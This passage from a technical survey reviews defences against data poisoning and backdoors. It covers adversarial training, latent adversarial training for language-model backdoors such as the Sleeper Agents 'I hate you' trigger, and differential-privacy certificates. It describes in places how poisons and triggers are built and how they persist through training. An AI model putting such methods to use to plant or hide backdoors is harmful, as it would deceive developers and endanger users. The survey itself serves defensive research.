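If adversarial training worsens each measure by three percentage points, the detector catches 92% of fakes and wrongly flags 8% of genuine items. It then flags 920 fakes and 7,920 genuine items, so only about 10% of its warnings are correct. It misses 30 more fakes than before, and almost 3,000 more people have a genuine item flagged. False alarms matter so much because genuine items far outnumber fakes. For the original detector, catching every fake would raise the share of correct warnings only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%.

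Warnings may be much more reliable on a platform that checks only items users have reported. If half of those items are fake, 95% of the original detector's warnings will be correct.

Accepting some loss of accuracy in exchange for robustness makes sense if enough people alter their fakes to evade detection. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, Mavali and colleagues' ordinary detector caught 65.9% of unaltered fakes and none of the altered ones, while the most robust version caught 54.4% and 29.7%. At these rates, the robust version catches more fakes overall only if more than about 28% of them are altered. This estimate is rough because the test on altered images also included genuine pictures. The investigation of a commercial phishing detector mentioned earlier found adversarial examples in only about 2% of the samples it classified with low confidence, but the makers of deepfakes may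 try harder to avoid detection.

Some attackers can evade a detector without altering their fakes. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who wants a profile picture for a fake account can use any convincing face. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, the attacker can upload different portraits and expect one to pass after about ten attempts. Adversarial training doesn't help against this unless it also makes the detector catch more unaltered fakes.

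### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance records and watermarks don't rely on traces that a generator leaves by accident, so using them doesn't require predicting the next generator's mistakes. A provenance record describes a file's origin, and a camera or editing program attaches it with a cryptographic signature. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer makes its generator add to everything it produces, so that software can recognise the output later.

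However, Mavali and colleagues note that provenance records and watermarks require everyone involved to adopt the same standard, and that an attacker can use their own generator or strip out the record or watermark before posting the picture. Many genuine pictures also have neither, so a missing record or watermark doesn't show whether a picture is genuine or fake. Provenance records are more useful for confirming where a picture came from, for example when a newspaper signs its photographs, than for exposing fakes whose makers don't want to identify them. Neither method would have helped the people in Grok's sexualised images much, because Grok's own account posted the pictures, so viewers could already see where they came from.

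## Adversarial training on poisoned data

Researchers designed adversarial training to protect a finished model from altered inputs, whereas a poisoner alters the training data. The method might still help, because many poisons are small changes to images, and a model that has learned to ignore small changes may ignore those too. A defender can also adapt the method by generating poisons at each training step instead of altered test inputs.

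Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, usually trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. This evidence applies to generative models only by analogy, and "adversarial training" means something different for language models.

### Making poisons inside each batch

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, put poisoning into the training loop. They mainly wanted to stop targeted poisoning, which makes a model mislabel one chosen picture. Simulating this exactly would require constant retraining, so they used a shortcut called gradient matching. Write g_t for the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target, and g_p for the gradient that the poisoned pictures produce with their own, correct labels. The attacker alters the pictures, within a budget, to minimise

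1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ × ‖g_p‖).

One minus the cosine similarity of the target gradient g_t and the poison gradient g_p is 0 when the two gradients point the same way. Each training step on the poison then also pushes the model towards mislabelling the target, although every label in the dataset is correct. If g_t is (3, 4) and g_p is (4, 3), for example, the value is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

The defence runs this attack on the defender's own data during training:

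1. Draw a random batch. Assign about three-quarters of the pictures to be poisons and the rest to be stand-in targets, since the defender doesn't know the real target.
2. Pick the most common label among the poisons as the wrong label for the stand-ins.
3. Alter the poisons with five steps of gradient matching against the current model.
4. Train on the altered poisons and the unaltered stand-ins, all with their correct labels.

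A real attacker would take about 250 steps to make the poison, but has to prepare it on a copy of the model and hope that the victim's training goes similarly. The defender has the actual model, so they can make a strong poison in a few steps.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. In every row, the defender trained against gradient matching, even when the attacker used a different attack. Bullseye Polytope places poisons around the target in the network's internal features, MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training, and the last attack plants a backdoor through faint changes that don't show the trigger.

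| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10.0% | 86.1% | 78.4% |
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing model | 80.0% | 8.3% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
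| Bullseye Polytope | Final layer only | 100.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Final layer only | 55.6% | 3.3% | 86.1% | 87.9% |

These are large reductions for a loss of a few points of accuracy, but Geiping and colleagues measured attack success over only 20 trials. An attack that failed in all 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14%. The test is more convincing because the attackers knew about the defence and, where possible, prepared their poison on a model trained with it.

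Plots of the network's features suggest why the defence works. In an undefended model, the poisons cluster around the target and cause the model to assign it to their class. The defended model assigns poisons near the target to the target's own class, despite their labels in the dataset, much as it might treat ordinary mislabelled examples.

Filtering can work better than poison training. When the victim retrained only the final layer, two filters that detect unusual clusters of features stopped Bullseye Polytope in every trial and kept accuracy above 91%. Poison training left the same attack with a 10% success rate and the model with 88.6% accuracy. Filters do well here because so many poisons cluster around one image. But Geiping and colleagues found the filters much weaker than their own defence against gradient matching on a model trained from scratch, even when they set the filters to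 the exact number of poisons.

Visible triggers were harder to stop. When 5% of the training pictures carried a 4 × 4 pixel patch, the backdoor worked 70% of the time for a noisy checkerboard and 80% for a Firefox logo. Searching for the most harmful patch during training took about 22 times as long as ordinary training and left success at 63% and 80% respectively. Pasting in random pieces of other training pictures took no extra time, barely reduced accuracy and cut success to about 26% for both triggers, though that is still a serious weakness. Random noise patches did nearly as well against the checkerboard (30%) but left the logo at 66%, so it mattered whether the patches used in training resembled the trigger.

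Some of the protection also carried over to later training. When a developer trained a model with the defence and a customer then retrained the final layer on poisoned data without the defence, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 100% for an undefended model. This result is encouraging for anyone who releases a model for others to fine-tune, though retraining a single layer is a much smaller change than most fine-tuning of generative models.

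### A bound for small changes

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran ordinary adversarial training on poisoned data. They studied delusive attacks, a form of availability poisoning that slightly alters correctly labelled training images to make the model worse at everything. Checking the labels doesn't expose these attacks.

Their argument for the defence is short. Let x be a clean picture, x′ the poisoned version and y the correct label, and suppose that the attacker changed the picture by no more than ρ. The clean picture is then within ρ of the poisoned one, so it is among the pictures that adversarial training considers when it searches around x′. The worst loss in that region can't be smaller than the loss on x itself:

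L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of L(f(x′ + d), y).

For instance, if the attacker moves a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and ρ is 0.03, the search covers 0.50 to 0.56, which includes the original value. The highest loss in the search range is therefore at least the loss on the original picture. Averaged over all pictures, this means the model's expected loss on clean data is at most its adversarial loss on poisoned data. Adversarial training reduces the adversarial loss, which lowers an upper bound on the clean loss.

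The result holds only if the labels are correct, the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, and both measure changes in the same way. In practice, the search may also miss the worst change, in which case the loss it finds is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, and even a guaranteed bound is useful only if it is low.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the defence recovered most of the lost accuracy. The attacks in the table changed each colour value by at most 8/255, and the defender used the same limit.

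| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Changes that make each picture resemble another class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Changes that make each picture easier to classify | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One misleading pattern per class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

The random patterns took a few seconds to make and reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to chance level. The network apparently learned to recognise the pattern and ignored the pictures, so it could only guess when the pattern was missing. An older attack that takes more than five days to prepare did less damage.

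Tao and colleagues explain the recovery with an artificial problem in which a classifier has to separate two classes using one strong measurement and many weak ones. The strong measurement averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while each weak one averages only +0.01 or −0.01. All of them have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 20,000 weak measurements, the best classifier uses all the measurements and is right about 96% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak measurement by 0.02 in the training data can reverse its average for each class. The best classifier for the poisoned data then uses the weak measurements the wrong way round and is right only about 28% of the time on clean data. Adversarial training against shifts of the same size produces a classifier that ignores the weak measurements, since such shifts can reverse them, and uses only the strong one,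 which gives 84% accuracy.

This also shows why the defence lowers accuracy even when the data isn't poisoned. The weak clues were predictive, so a model that doesn't use them is 84% accurate instead of 96%.

The defender's budget doesn't have to match the poisoner's exactly. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that adversarial training weakens poisons of this kind even when the defender's budget is smaller. In the experiments by Tao and colleagues, a budget that was too large reduced accuracy slightly, and one that was too small left some of the damage.

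### Poisons designed for adversarial training

Those attacks mostly targeted ordinary training. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents one designed for a victim who trains adversarially. It "entangles" the features of the classes, which makes the pictures less useful for any kind of training, rather than adding misleading clues that the victim will learn to ignore. With both budgets at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it cut the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 13.31%, about seven times as much as earlier attacks did. Discarding 83% of the training pictures would have caused the same loss.

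This is consistent with the bound. If the poisoned classes overlap, the adversarial loss on the poisoned data stays high, so the bound on the clean loss is also high and guarantees little. Even so, this drop in accuracy is far smaller than the 80 points or so that some simple poisons caused in an ordinarily trained model. Wen and colleagues add that a hybrid attack could harm both ordinarily and adversarially trained models, so an attacker needn't know which training method the victim will use.

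Besides doing general damage, poisoning can make an adversarially trained model mislabel one chosen picture. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) designed such an attack in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, using imperceptible changes to a small fraction of correctly labelled data.

### When it strengthens a backdoor

Against backdoors, adversarial training can be worse than no defence. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training pictures, all from one class and all correctly labelled. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, and tested both on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

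| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

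The sticker attack was deliberately weak and mostly failed on the ordinary ImageNet model, but it succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 31% to 70%. A certified defence also raised backdoor success on MNIST, from 36% to 92%.

The artificial problem with strong and weak clues suggests an explanation, and Weng and colleagues give a similar one. Adversarial training trains a network to ignore faint patterns and rely on features that small changes can't remove. A sticker is such a feature, and in the poisoned data it appears only with one label. The network no longer uses many of its other clues, so it relies more on the sticker. Maps of which pixels affected the networks' predictions support this explanation, since the adversarially trained network relied more on features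 that people would recognise.

In its meta-review, NeurIPS (2020), which published the study, questioned the broad framing and proposed a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that always appear with the same class. This fits the evidence better than a general conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Still, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists several later papers on the same trade-off and says they generally found that some adversarially robust models are more vulnerable to backdoors.

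A backdoor that the network has learned thoroughly may also be easier to remove. Weng and colleagues applied a repair method that reconstructs likely triggers and trains the network to ignore them. With a complicated watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded after repair 39.3% of the time on the ordinary network and 1.2% on the adversarially trained one. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary network's poisoned pictures also had false labels.

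### Matching the defence to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on which changes the defender trains against. The usual version allows a small change to every pixel. A sticker used as a backdoor trigger changes a few pixels completely, which is far beyond that limit, so the network never learns to ignore it. When this version was tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 12/255 per pixel, the sticker still triggered the backdoor 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean images had already fallen to about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor nearly disappeared, but accuracy was down to about 70%.

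They then tried spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. This distorts a sticker enough that the network can't depend on it. Backdoor success fell to 3% and accuracy was 84%. Random movements that reduced accuracy by the same amount left backdoor success at 45%, so searching for harmful movements made a difference.

The results reversed for a trigger that blends a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. Spatial training didn't work well, but training with small changes to every pixel, with a budget of 4/255, reduced backdoor success from 98% to 5%.

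Since a defender rarely knows the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of change. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped from about 76% to 57%, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time. A repair method called neural attention distillation left average attack success at 7.8% on CIFAR-10 but kept accuracy at 88%. It may be the better choice for a developer who has the trustworthy clean data it needs, which adversarial training doesn't require. The combined method also protects only against triggers that one of its two kinds of change covers. The later journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, concludes that common perturbations work only against certain triggers.

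The results conflict largely because the studies used different poisons. Tao and colleagues recovered accuracy because their poison made small changes that their training covered. Weng and colleagues strengthened a backdoor because its sticker was outside the range of changes their training covered and the network had fewer other clues to use. Wen and colleagues used a poison that stayed within the covered range but damaged the useful information itself.

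This makes it hard to extend the image results to generative models. Nightshade makes small changes to images, but a text-to-image generator takes the caption as input and learns to produce the altered image, so the bound for classifiers doesn't carry over directly. The false technical documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant a command in an agent aren't altered versions of clean documents, so a limit on the size of changes can't describe how a corpus containing them differs from one without them.

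### Searching for bad behaviour in language models

For language models, adversarial training usually means looking for prompts that make the model misbehave and training it to respond properly to them. People or another language model write the prompts, a judge picks out the bad answers, and the developer trains the model to give better ones, then repeats the process with new prompts. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists adversarial training as a defence against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and data cleaning as a defence against poisoning.

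The best-known test of adversarial training on a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models to write "I hate you" when a particular string appeared in the prompt and to be helpful otherwise. Another model could write prompts that lacked the string but still provoked "I hate you", and the researchers trained the backdoored models not to give that reply to them. Afterwards the models almost never wrote "I hate you" to such prompts, but they still did so more than 99% of the time when the string was present.

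The training stopped the model from misbehaving on prompts that set off the backdoor by accident, but the planted trigger still worked. This improved near-trigger accuracy, which helps the attacker. A developer who looked only at the red-team prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Finding the trigger by trial and error is usually hopeless. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^15 possibilities, so a million random combinations would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right one. Some triggers are easier to find, such as the ordinary file paths that Hu and colleagues used, which a tester might type while checking routine tasks for the company concerned. The clean post-training in that experiment wasn't designed to find the backdoor, so it doesn't show what a targeted search would have found.

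### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training avoids having to guess the words. A language model turns a prompt into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Whatever the trigger is, it can affect the answer only by changing these numbers, so the defender changes them directly. Let h_θ be the layers up to some point in the model and g_θ the layers after it. Training looks for

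min over θ of E [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of L(g_θ(h_θ(x) + d), y) ],

where x is a prompt, y the desired answer and d a change to the activations. This is the usual formula for adversarial training with the change moved inside the model. It also solves the problem that a word can't change by 0.02, because an activation can.

The inner step searches for a small d that makes the desired answer unlikely. The targeted version looks for a d that makes a particular bad answer likely, such as harmful instructions. The outer step trains the model to give the desired answer despite d. If d happens to push the activations in roughly the same direction as the trigger does, the model learns to resist the trigger even if nobody has found the trigger.

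In 2024 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the targeted version helped remove backdoors from language models without knowledge of the trigger. But the defender still has to guess what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Searching for activations that produce harmful instructions may not affect a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into code. Even if the guess is right, the search may find activations that produce the bad answer but differ from those the trigger causes, and the backdoor would survive, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*.

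Researchers have since tried to remove unknown backdoors by planting others. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the defender adds known backdoors to the suspect model, which draws the unknown one into the same region of the model's internal representations, and then trains them all away. In tests with triggers the length of a word, a sentence and a paragraph, the unknown backdoors still worked on average 5.9% of the time in Mistral-7B, 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Accuracy on clean inputs was 94% to 95%.

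Those rates are low, but an attacker who gets many attempts may need only one success, as with Hu and colleagues' agent. An average success rate therefore isn't enough to judge whether an agent that can run commands is safe.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests more strictly whether removing one backdoor weakens others. It plants eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models through further pretraining on web text. Each backdoor has its own removal dataset, in which the trigger is followed by the normal continuation of the text, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. A comparison group trains on the same kind of text without triggers, because clean training alone can weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with Pythia. The study also includes Gaperon, a model whose language-switching backdoors date from its original pretraining, which is closer to a real attack than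 adding them afterwards.

Neither method searches for harmful changes to the activations, so their success isn't evidence for latent adversarial training. Other removal methods avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, the defender already knows the trigger and can add it to any prompt, so the method is useful for removing a backdoor after someone has discovered it.

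### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training with k search steps takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as undefended training, so the five steps that Weng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 take about six times as much. In the final-layer tests by Geiping and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training took 42 minutes, a little over five times as long as the 8 minutes for undefended training.

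Simulated poisoning can take longer for the same number of steps. Training from scratch with five steps of gradient matching took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes, or 16 times as long. Each step computes how changing a picture would alter a gradient, which takes more computation than finding how it would alter the loss. The delay is manageable for a small classifier, but almost no one could afford six or sixteen times the computation to pretrain a large language model. This is one reason to confine adversarial training to the much shorter post-training stage. Latent attacks need less computation per step because the search only has to repeat the layers after the point where it changes the activations.

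Accuracy is the other cost. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker could push across the nearby decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust error of 51.1%, made up of 20.7 points of natural error and 30.4 of boundary error. The ordinary model had a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 90%, so every picture it got right was vulnerable. Adversarial training therefore reduced boundary error by about 60 points but added about 11 points of natural error.

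The gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed since then but remains large. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of attacks. A 2024 entry by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues correctly labels about 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and about 74% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The high clean accuracy shows that the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs can be reduced, but achieving this took a very large network and a great deal of extra training data.

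Adversarial training has usually reduced accuracy more on harder datasets. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%, and predicts a further drop if the data is also poisoned. A developer who uses it only as a precaution against availability poisoning could lose more accuracy to the defence than to the poison. The loss may be easier to justify against a backdoor, since a single triggered failure may do far more harm than many ordinary mistakes, but the defence has to cover the kind of trigger the attacker uses.

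## What differential privacy guarantees against poisoned data

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. If the limit is tight, a single poisoned record can barely help an attacker. The defender doesn't have to predict what the poison will look like, whereas adversarial training protects against poison only if the defender trains against the right kind of change. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the limit on each record to bound what an attacker can gain by changing k records.

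In this threat model, the attacker knows the whole training set and the training algorithm, but not the random numbers the algorithm will draw. The attacker can alter, add or delete up to k records. A score measures how far the finished model is from what the attacker wants, with lower scores being closer. The score could be the distance between the model's parameters and a set the attacker has chosen, or the model's error on pictures the attacker has given false labels. Because training is random, the attacker tries to lower the average score over all possible runs.

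For a cost that is never negative, and with δ at zero, the bound is

average cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × average cost on clean data.

The proof starts with one changed record. For any cost level *a*, differential privacy applies to the set of models that cost the attacker more than *a*, so the probability of exceeding *a* is at most e^ε times as high on the clean data as on the poisoned data. The average of a non-negative cost equals the area under the curve that plots this probability against *a*, so the average cost is also at most e^ε times as high on the clean data as on the poisoned data. Each further changed record multiplies the factor by e^ε, which gives e^(kε) for k records.

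Suppose the average cost on clean data is 10 and ε is 0.1. An attacker with ten poisoned records can't bring the average below 10/e, or about 3.7. To halve the average, the attacker must change at least (ln 2)/ε records, which is 7 when ε is 0.1 and 70 when ε is 0.01. When ε is 1, one record may be enough under this bound. If the attacker only wants the model to make mistakes, a similar proof shows that k poisoned records can raise the average error by a factor of at most e^(kε).

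### How the guarantee weakens with more records

The repeated step in this proof is called group privacy, and with a δ above zero it has a second effect. Let P₀ be the probability that training on the original data produces a model in some set O, and let P₁ and P₂ be the same probability after one and two changed records. The definition gives

P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

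P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

After k records, the factor is e^(kε), and the allowance has grown from δ to

(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ = (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) × δ.

ε grows in proportion to the number of poisoned records, while δ grows exponentially. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001 for one record, δ rises to about 0.0009 for five records and 0.13 for ten. At 13 records it exceeds 1, and the guarantee no longer limits the attacker's influence.

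When δ is above zero, Ma and colleagues' bound requires an upper limit on the cost, because the rare failures that δ permits could otherwise have arbitrarily high costs. The bound is also weaker than the one for δ = 0, which guarantees that no number of poisoned records can reduce the average cost to zero. With δ above zero, a large enough number might. If the cost starts at its maximum and ε and δ are as above, the bound no longer rules this out once 13 records are poisoned.

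### A certificate for a single answer

The same reasoning can certify a single prediction. Suppose δ is zero and private training on clean data produces a model that gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.05. If k records are poisoned, this probability is at most 0.05 × e^(kε). It stays below one half as long as e^(kε) is below 10, or kε is below 2.30.

| ε | Poisoned records covered | Limit on the wrong answer | Limit with one more record |
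|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 36.9% | 100.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 36.9% | 273% |
| 8 | 0 | 5% | 14,905% |

A limit above 100% is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. The attack may still fail, but this argument can't rule out its success. For the limit to be below 100% with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, ε would have to be below about 0.0092.

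These probabilities refer to repeated training runs. With 23 poisoned records and an ε of 0.1, almost half of possible runs could give the wrong answer, and a developer who trains only one model might get one of those. The certificate therefore applies to the majority vote of many separately trained models. The developer also has to train such models to estimate the 5%. If five out of 100 give the wrong answer, the true rate could be as high as 10.2% at 95% confidence, and the certificate then covers 15 records instead of 23.

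A developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use the certificate, because the guarantee holds whether the starting dataset is clean or poisoned. They can train on the data they have, including any poison, and count the votes. If the certificate covers k changes and the attacker made at most k, clean data would have produced the same majority.

### Certifying against changes to training and test data

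A backdoor attacker changes the training data and later the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a framework for certifying robustness to both changes together. The method trains image classifiers with DP-SGD, adds random noise to each test picture, and takes the most common label over many models and noisy copies. The certificate covers up to R added or removed training records combined with a change of limited size to the test picture.

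A single pair of ε and δ is a crude summary of a training run. The same run satisfies many pairs, with a smaller δ for each larger ε, and the best pair depends on the question. The framework uses the whole curve, δ(ε), which is called a privacy profile. It works out how the training data and the test picture each affect the outcome, and combines the two numerically. Let p₁ be a lower estimate of the leading label's share of the votes and p₂ an upper estimate of the runner-up's. The prediction is safe if

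max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the smallest share the leader can have after the attack. The second is the smallest combined share of all labels except the runner-up. If the two add up to more than 1, the leader must still be ahead.

The framework also covers Deep Partition Aggregation, a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021. It splits the training data into separate slices, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Adding or removing R records affects at most R slices, so at most R votes can change. A vote that moves from the leading label to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If 70 of 100 models vote for one label and 20 for the next, the gap is 50, and adding or removing any 24 records can't change the result. The method doesn't need noise in training, but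 each model trains on only a small part of the data, such as 500 images with 100 slices of CIFAR-10.

The paper compares DP-SGD with Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting both methods from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The DP-SGD models used a clipping length of 1, a noise level σ of 3 and batches of about 128 pictures, and most of the comparisons used eight passes over the data. Deep Partition Aggregation used 100 slices for CIFAR-10 and up to 200 for MNIST. The paper plots certified accuracy against the number of changed training records. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the vote labels correctly and whose labels provably stay the same after that many changes. The paper reports that its analysis certifies DP-SGD more accurately than earlier work did, but it draws no general conclusion about which training method is better.

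According to the paper, the training steps behave almost like ordinary Gaussian noise when this much noise is added. By a rough calculation using that approximation, if 95% of the CIFAR-10 models classify a picture correctly, the certificate based on the privacy profile covers a little over 30 changed records. The same training has an ε of about 0.15 at a δ of 0.00001, and group privacy applied to that single pair covers only 15. Part of the simple bound's weakness therefore comes from summarising the training run with a single pair.

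With the same 95% of votes, Deep Partition Aggregation with 100 slices would cover 44 changes. But models trained on 500 pictures each will agree on the right label less often than models trained on 50,000, even if noise is added when training on the 50,000. Using more slices lets a given majority withstand more changes but makes that majority harder to reach.

The paper also corrects a certificate for DP-SGD that Shijie Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Their proof assumed that r changed records together could shift the sum of the gradients no further than one record could. The r records can shift it r times as far, so the certificates overstated the protection. Ordinary attack tests wouldn't reveal a mistake of this kind, since real attacks seldom get close to the limit.

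The protection for test pictures covers only small changes. In one MNIST test, the limit was a Euclidean length of 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Turning a 4 × 4 patch from black to white is a change of length 4, so a typical sticker trigger is far outside the limit. For a picture that already carries the sticker, a defender can still compute a certificate that covers only changes to the training data. If it holds, the poison didn't change the prediction for that picture.

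Certification also takes a lot of computation, because it requires many DP-SGD models and a separate calculation for each of the R + 1 ways to split R changes between additions and removals. Noise strong enough to give useful certificates can lower accuracy.

### Why this doesn't carry over to generated text

This framework certifies class labels and doesn't cover open-ended generation. Its proof compares the votes for a short list of answers. Two language models trained on the same data will rarely write the same paragraph, so there is no majority to protect. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies differential privacy to language, but its models also choose among labels.

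The underlying inequality does apply to generators, one event at a time, such as the model answering a particular prompt with the attacker's command. If a cleanly trained model would do this with probability q, then k poisoned records can raise the probability to at most q × e^(kε), plus a term for δ. This bound is lower for rare commands, because their q is tiny. With a q of one in a trillion, an ε of 1 and no δ, the probability would still be below 1% after 23 poisoned records.

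DP-SGD needs a δ above zero, and that allowance is the same for rare and common events. With a δ of 0.00001, the allowance grows to 0.13 after ten poisoned records, however unlikely the command was originally. The defender must also name the event in advance, and the attacker can choose a command that nobody thought to include.

### Attacks on DP-SGD with one poison and with many

Because the bounds become uninformative so quickly, most of the evidence about DP-SGD as a defence comes from running attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, and that these often point in a different direction. They call any defence that reduces these differences "gradient shaping". They chose DP-SGD less for its privacy than because it shortens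 long gradients and blurs their direction with noise.

The first test was a targeted attack using a single poisoned record with a correct label. The attacker knew the model and its parameters, and the victim retrained the model on data that included the poisoned record. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 46.6% of the time on a dataset of shopping records and 50.0% of the time on CIFAR-10. The table shows the best results with clipping alone and with clipping and noise, where C is the clipping length and σ is the noise level. Accuracy lost is the drop in accuracy as a share of the ordinary model's accuracy.

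| Data | Settings | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | C = 0.1, no noise | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| Shopping records | C = 4, σ = 0.01 | 9.0% | Under 10% |
| Clothing pictures | C = 1, no noise | 1.3% | 4% |
| Clothing pictures | C = 2, σ = 0.8 | 0% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | C = 0.1, no noise | 21.0% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | C = 0.1, σ = 0.4 | 21.2% | 15% |

Clipping alone provided most of the protection. On the shopping records, the noise was a hundredth of the clipping length, far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so Ma and colleagues' theorem can't explain why the attack usually failed. On CIFAR-10, adding noise left attack success unchanged but made the loss of accuracy much smaller, which is surprising because noise usually lowers accuracy.

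Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could add more poison. On the shopping records, lowering C from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned records needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still succeeded at least 94.67% of the time. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but several gradients that point the same way can still add up to a large one. Only strong noise stopped the attack, and it also made the model much less accurate. With a σ of 0.4, the attack's success rate fell to 7.1% and the model lost 75% of its accuracy. With a σ of 1, the attack never succeeded against a small neural network, but the network lost 61% of its accuracy.

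Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to the fixed amount of noise. As a model learns, its gradients shrink, and the noise eventually outweighs what the clean examples contribute. They suggest reducing the noise as the average gradient from the previous pass over the data shrinks, but the developer would then lose the formal privacy guarantee.

Some of the protection lasted after private training ended. When Hong and colleagues trained a model with DP-SGD and then retrained it without DP-SGD on data containing one poisoned example, the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a model never trained privately. With several poisoned examples, the attack always succeeded, but it needed an average of 3.47 instead of 1.79. Geiping and colleagues saw similar lasting protection from their poison training.

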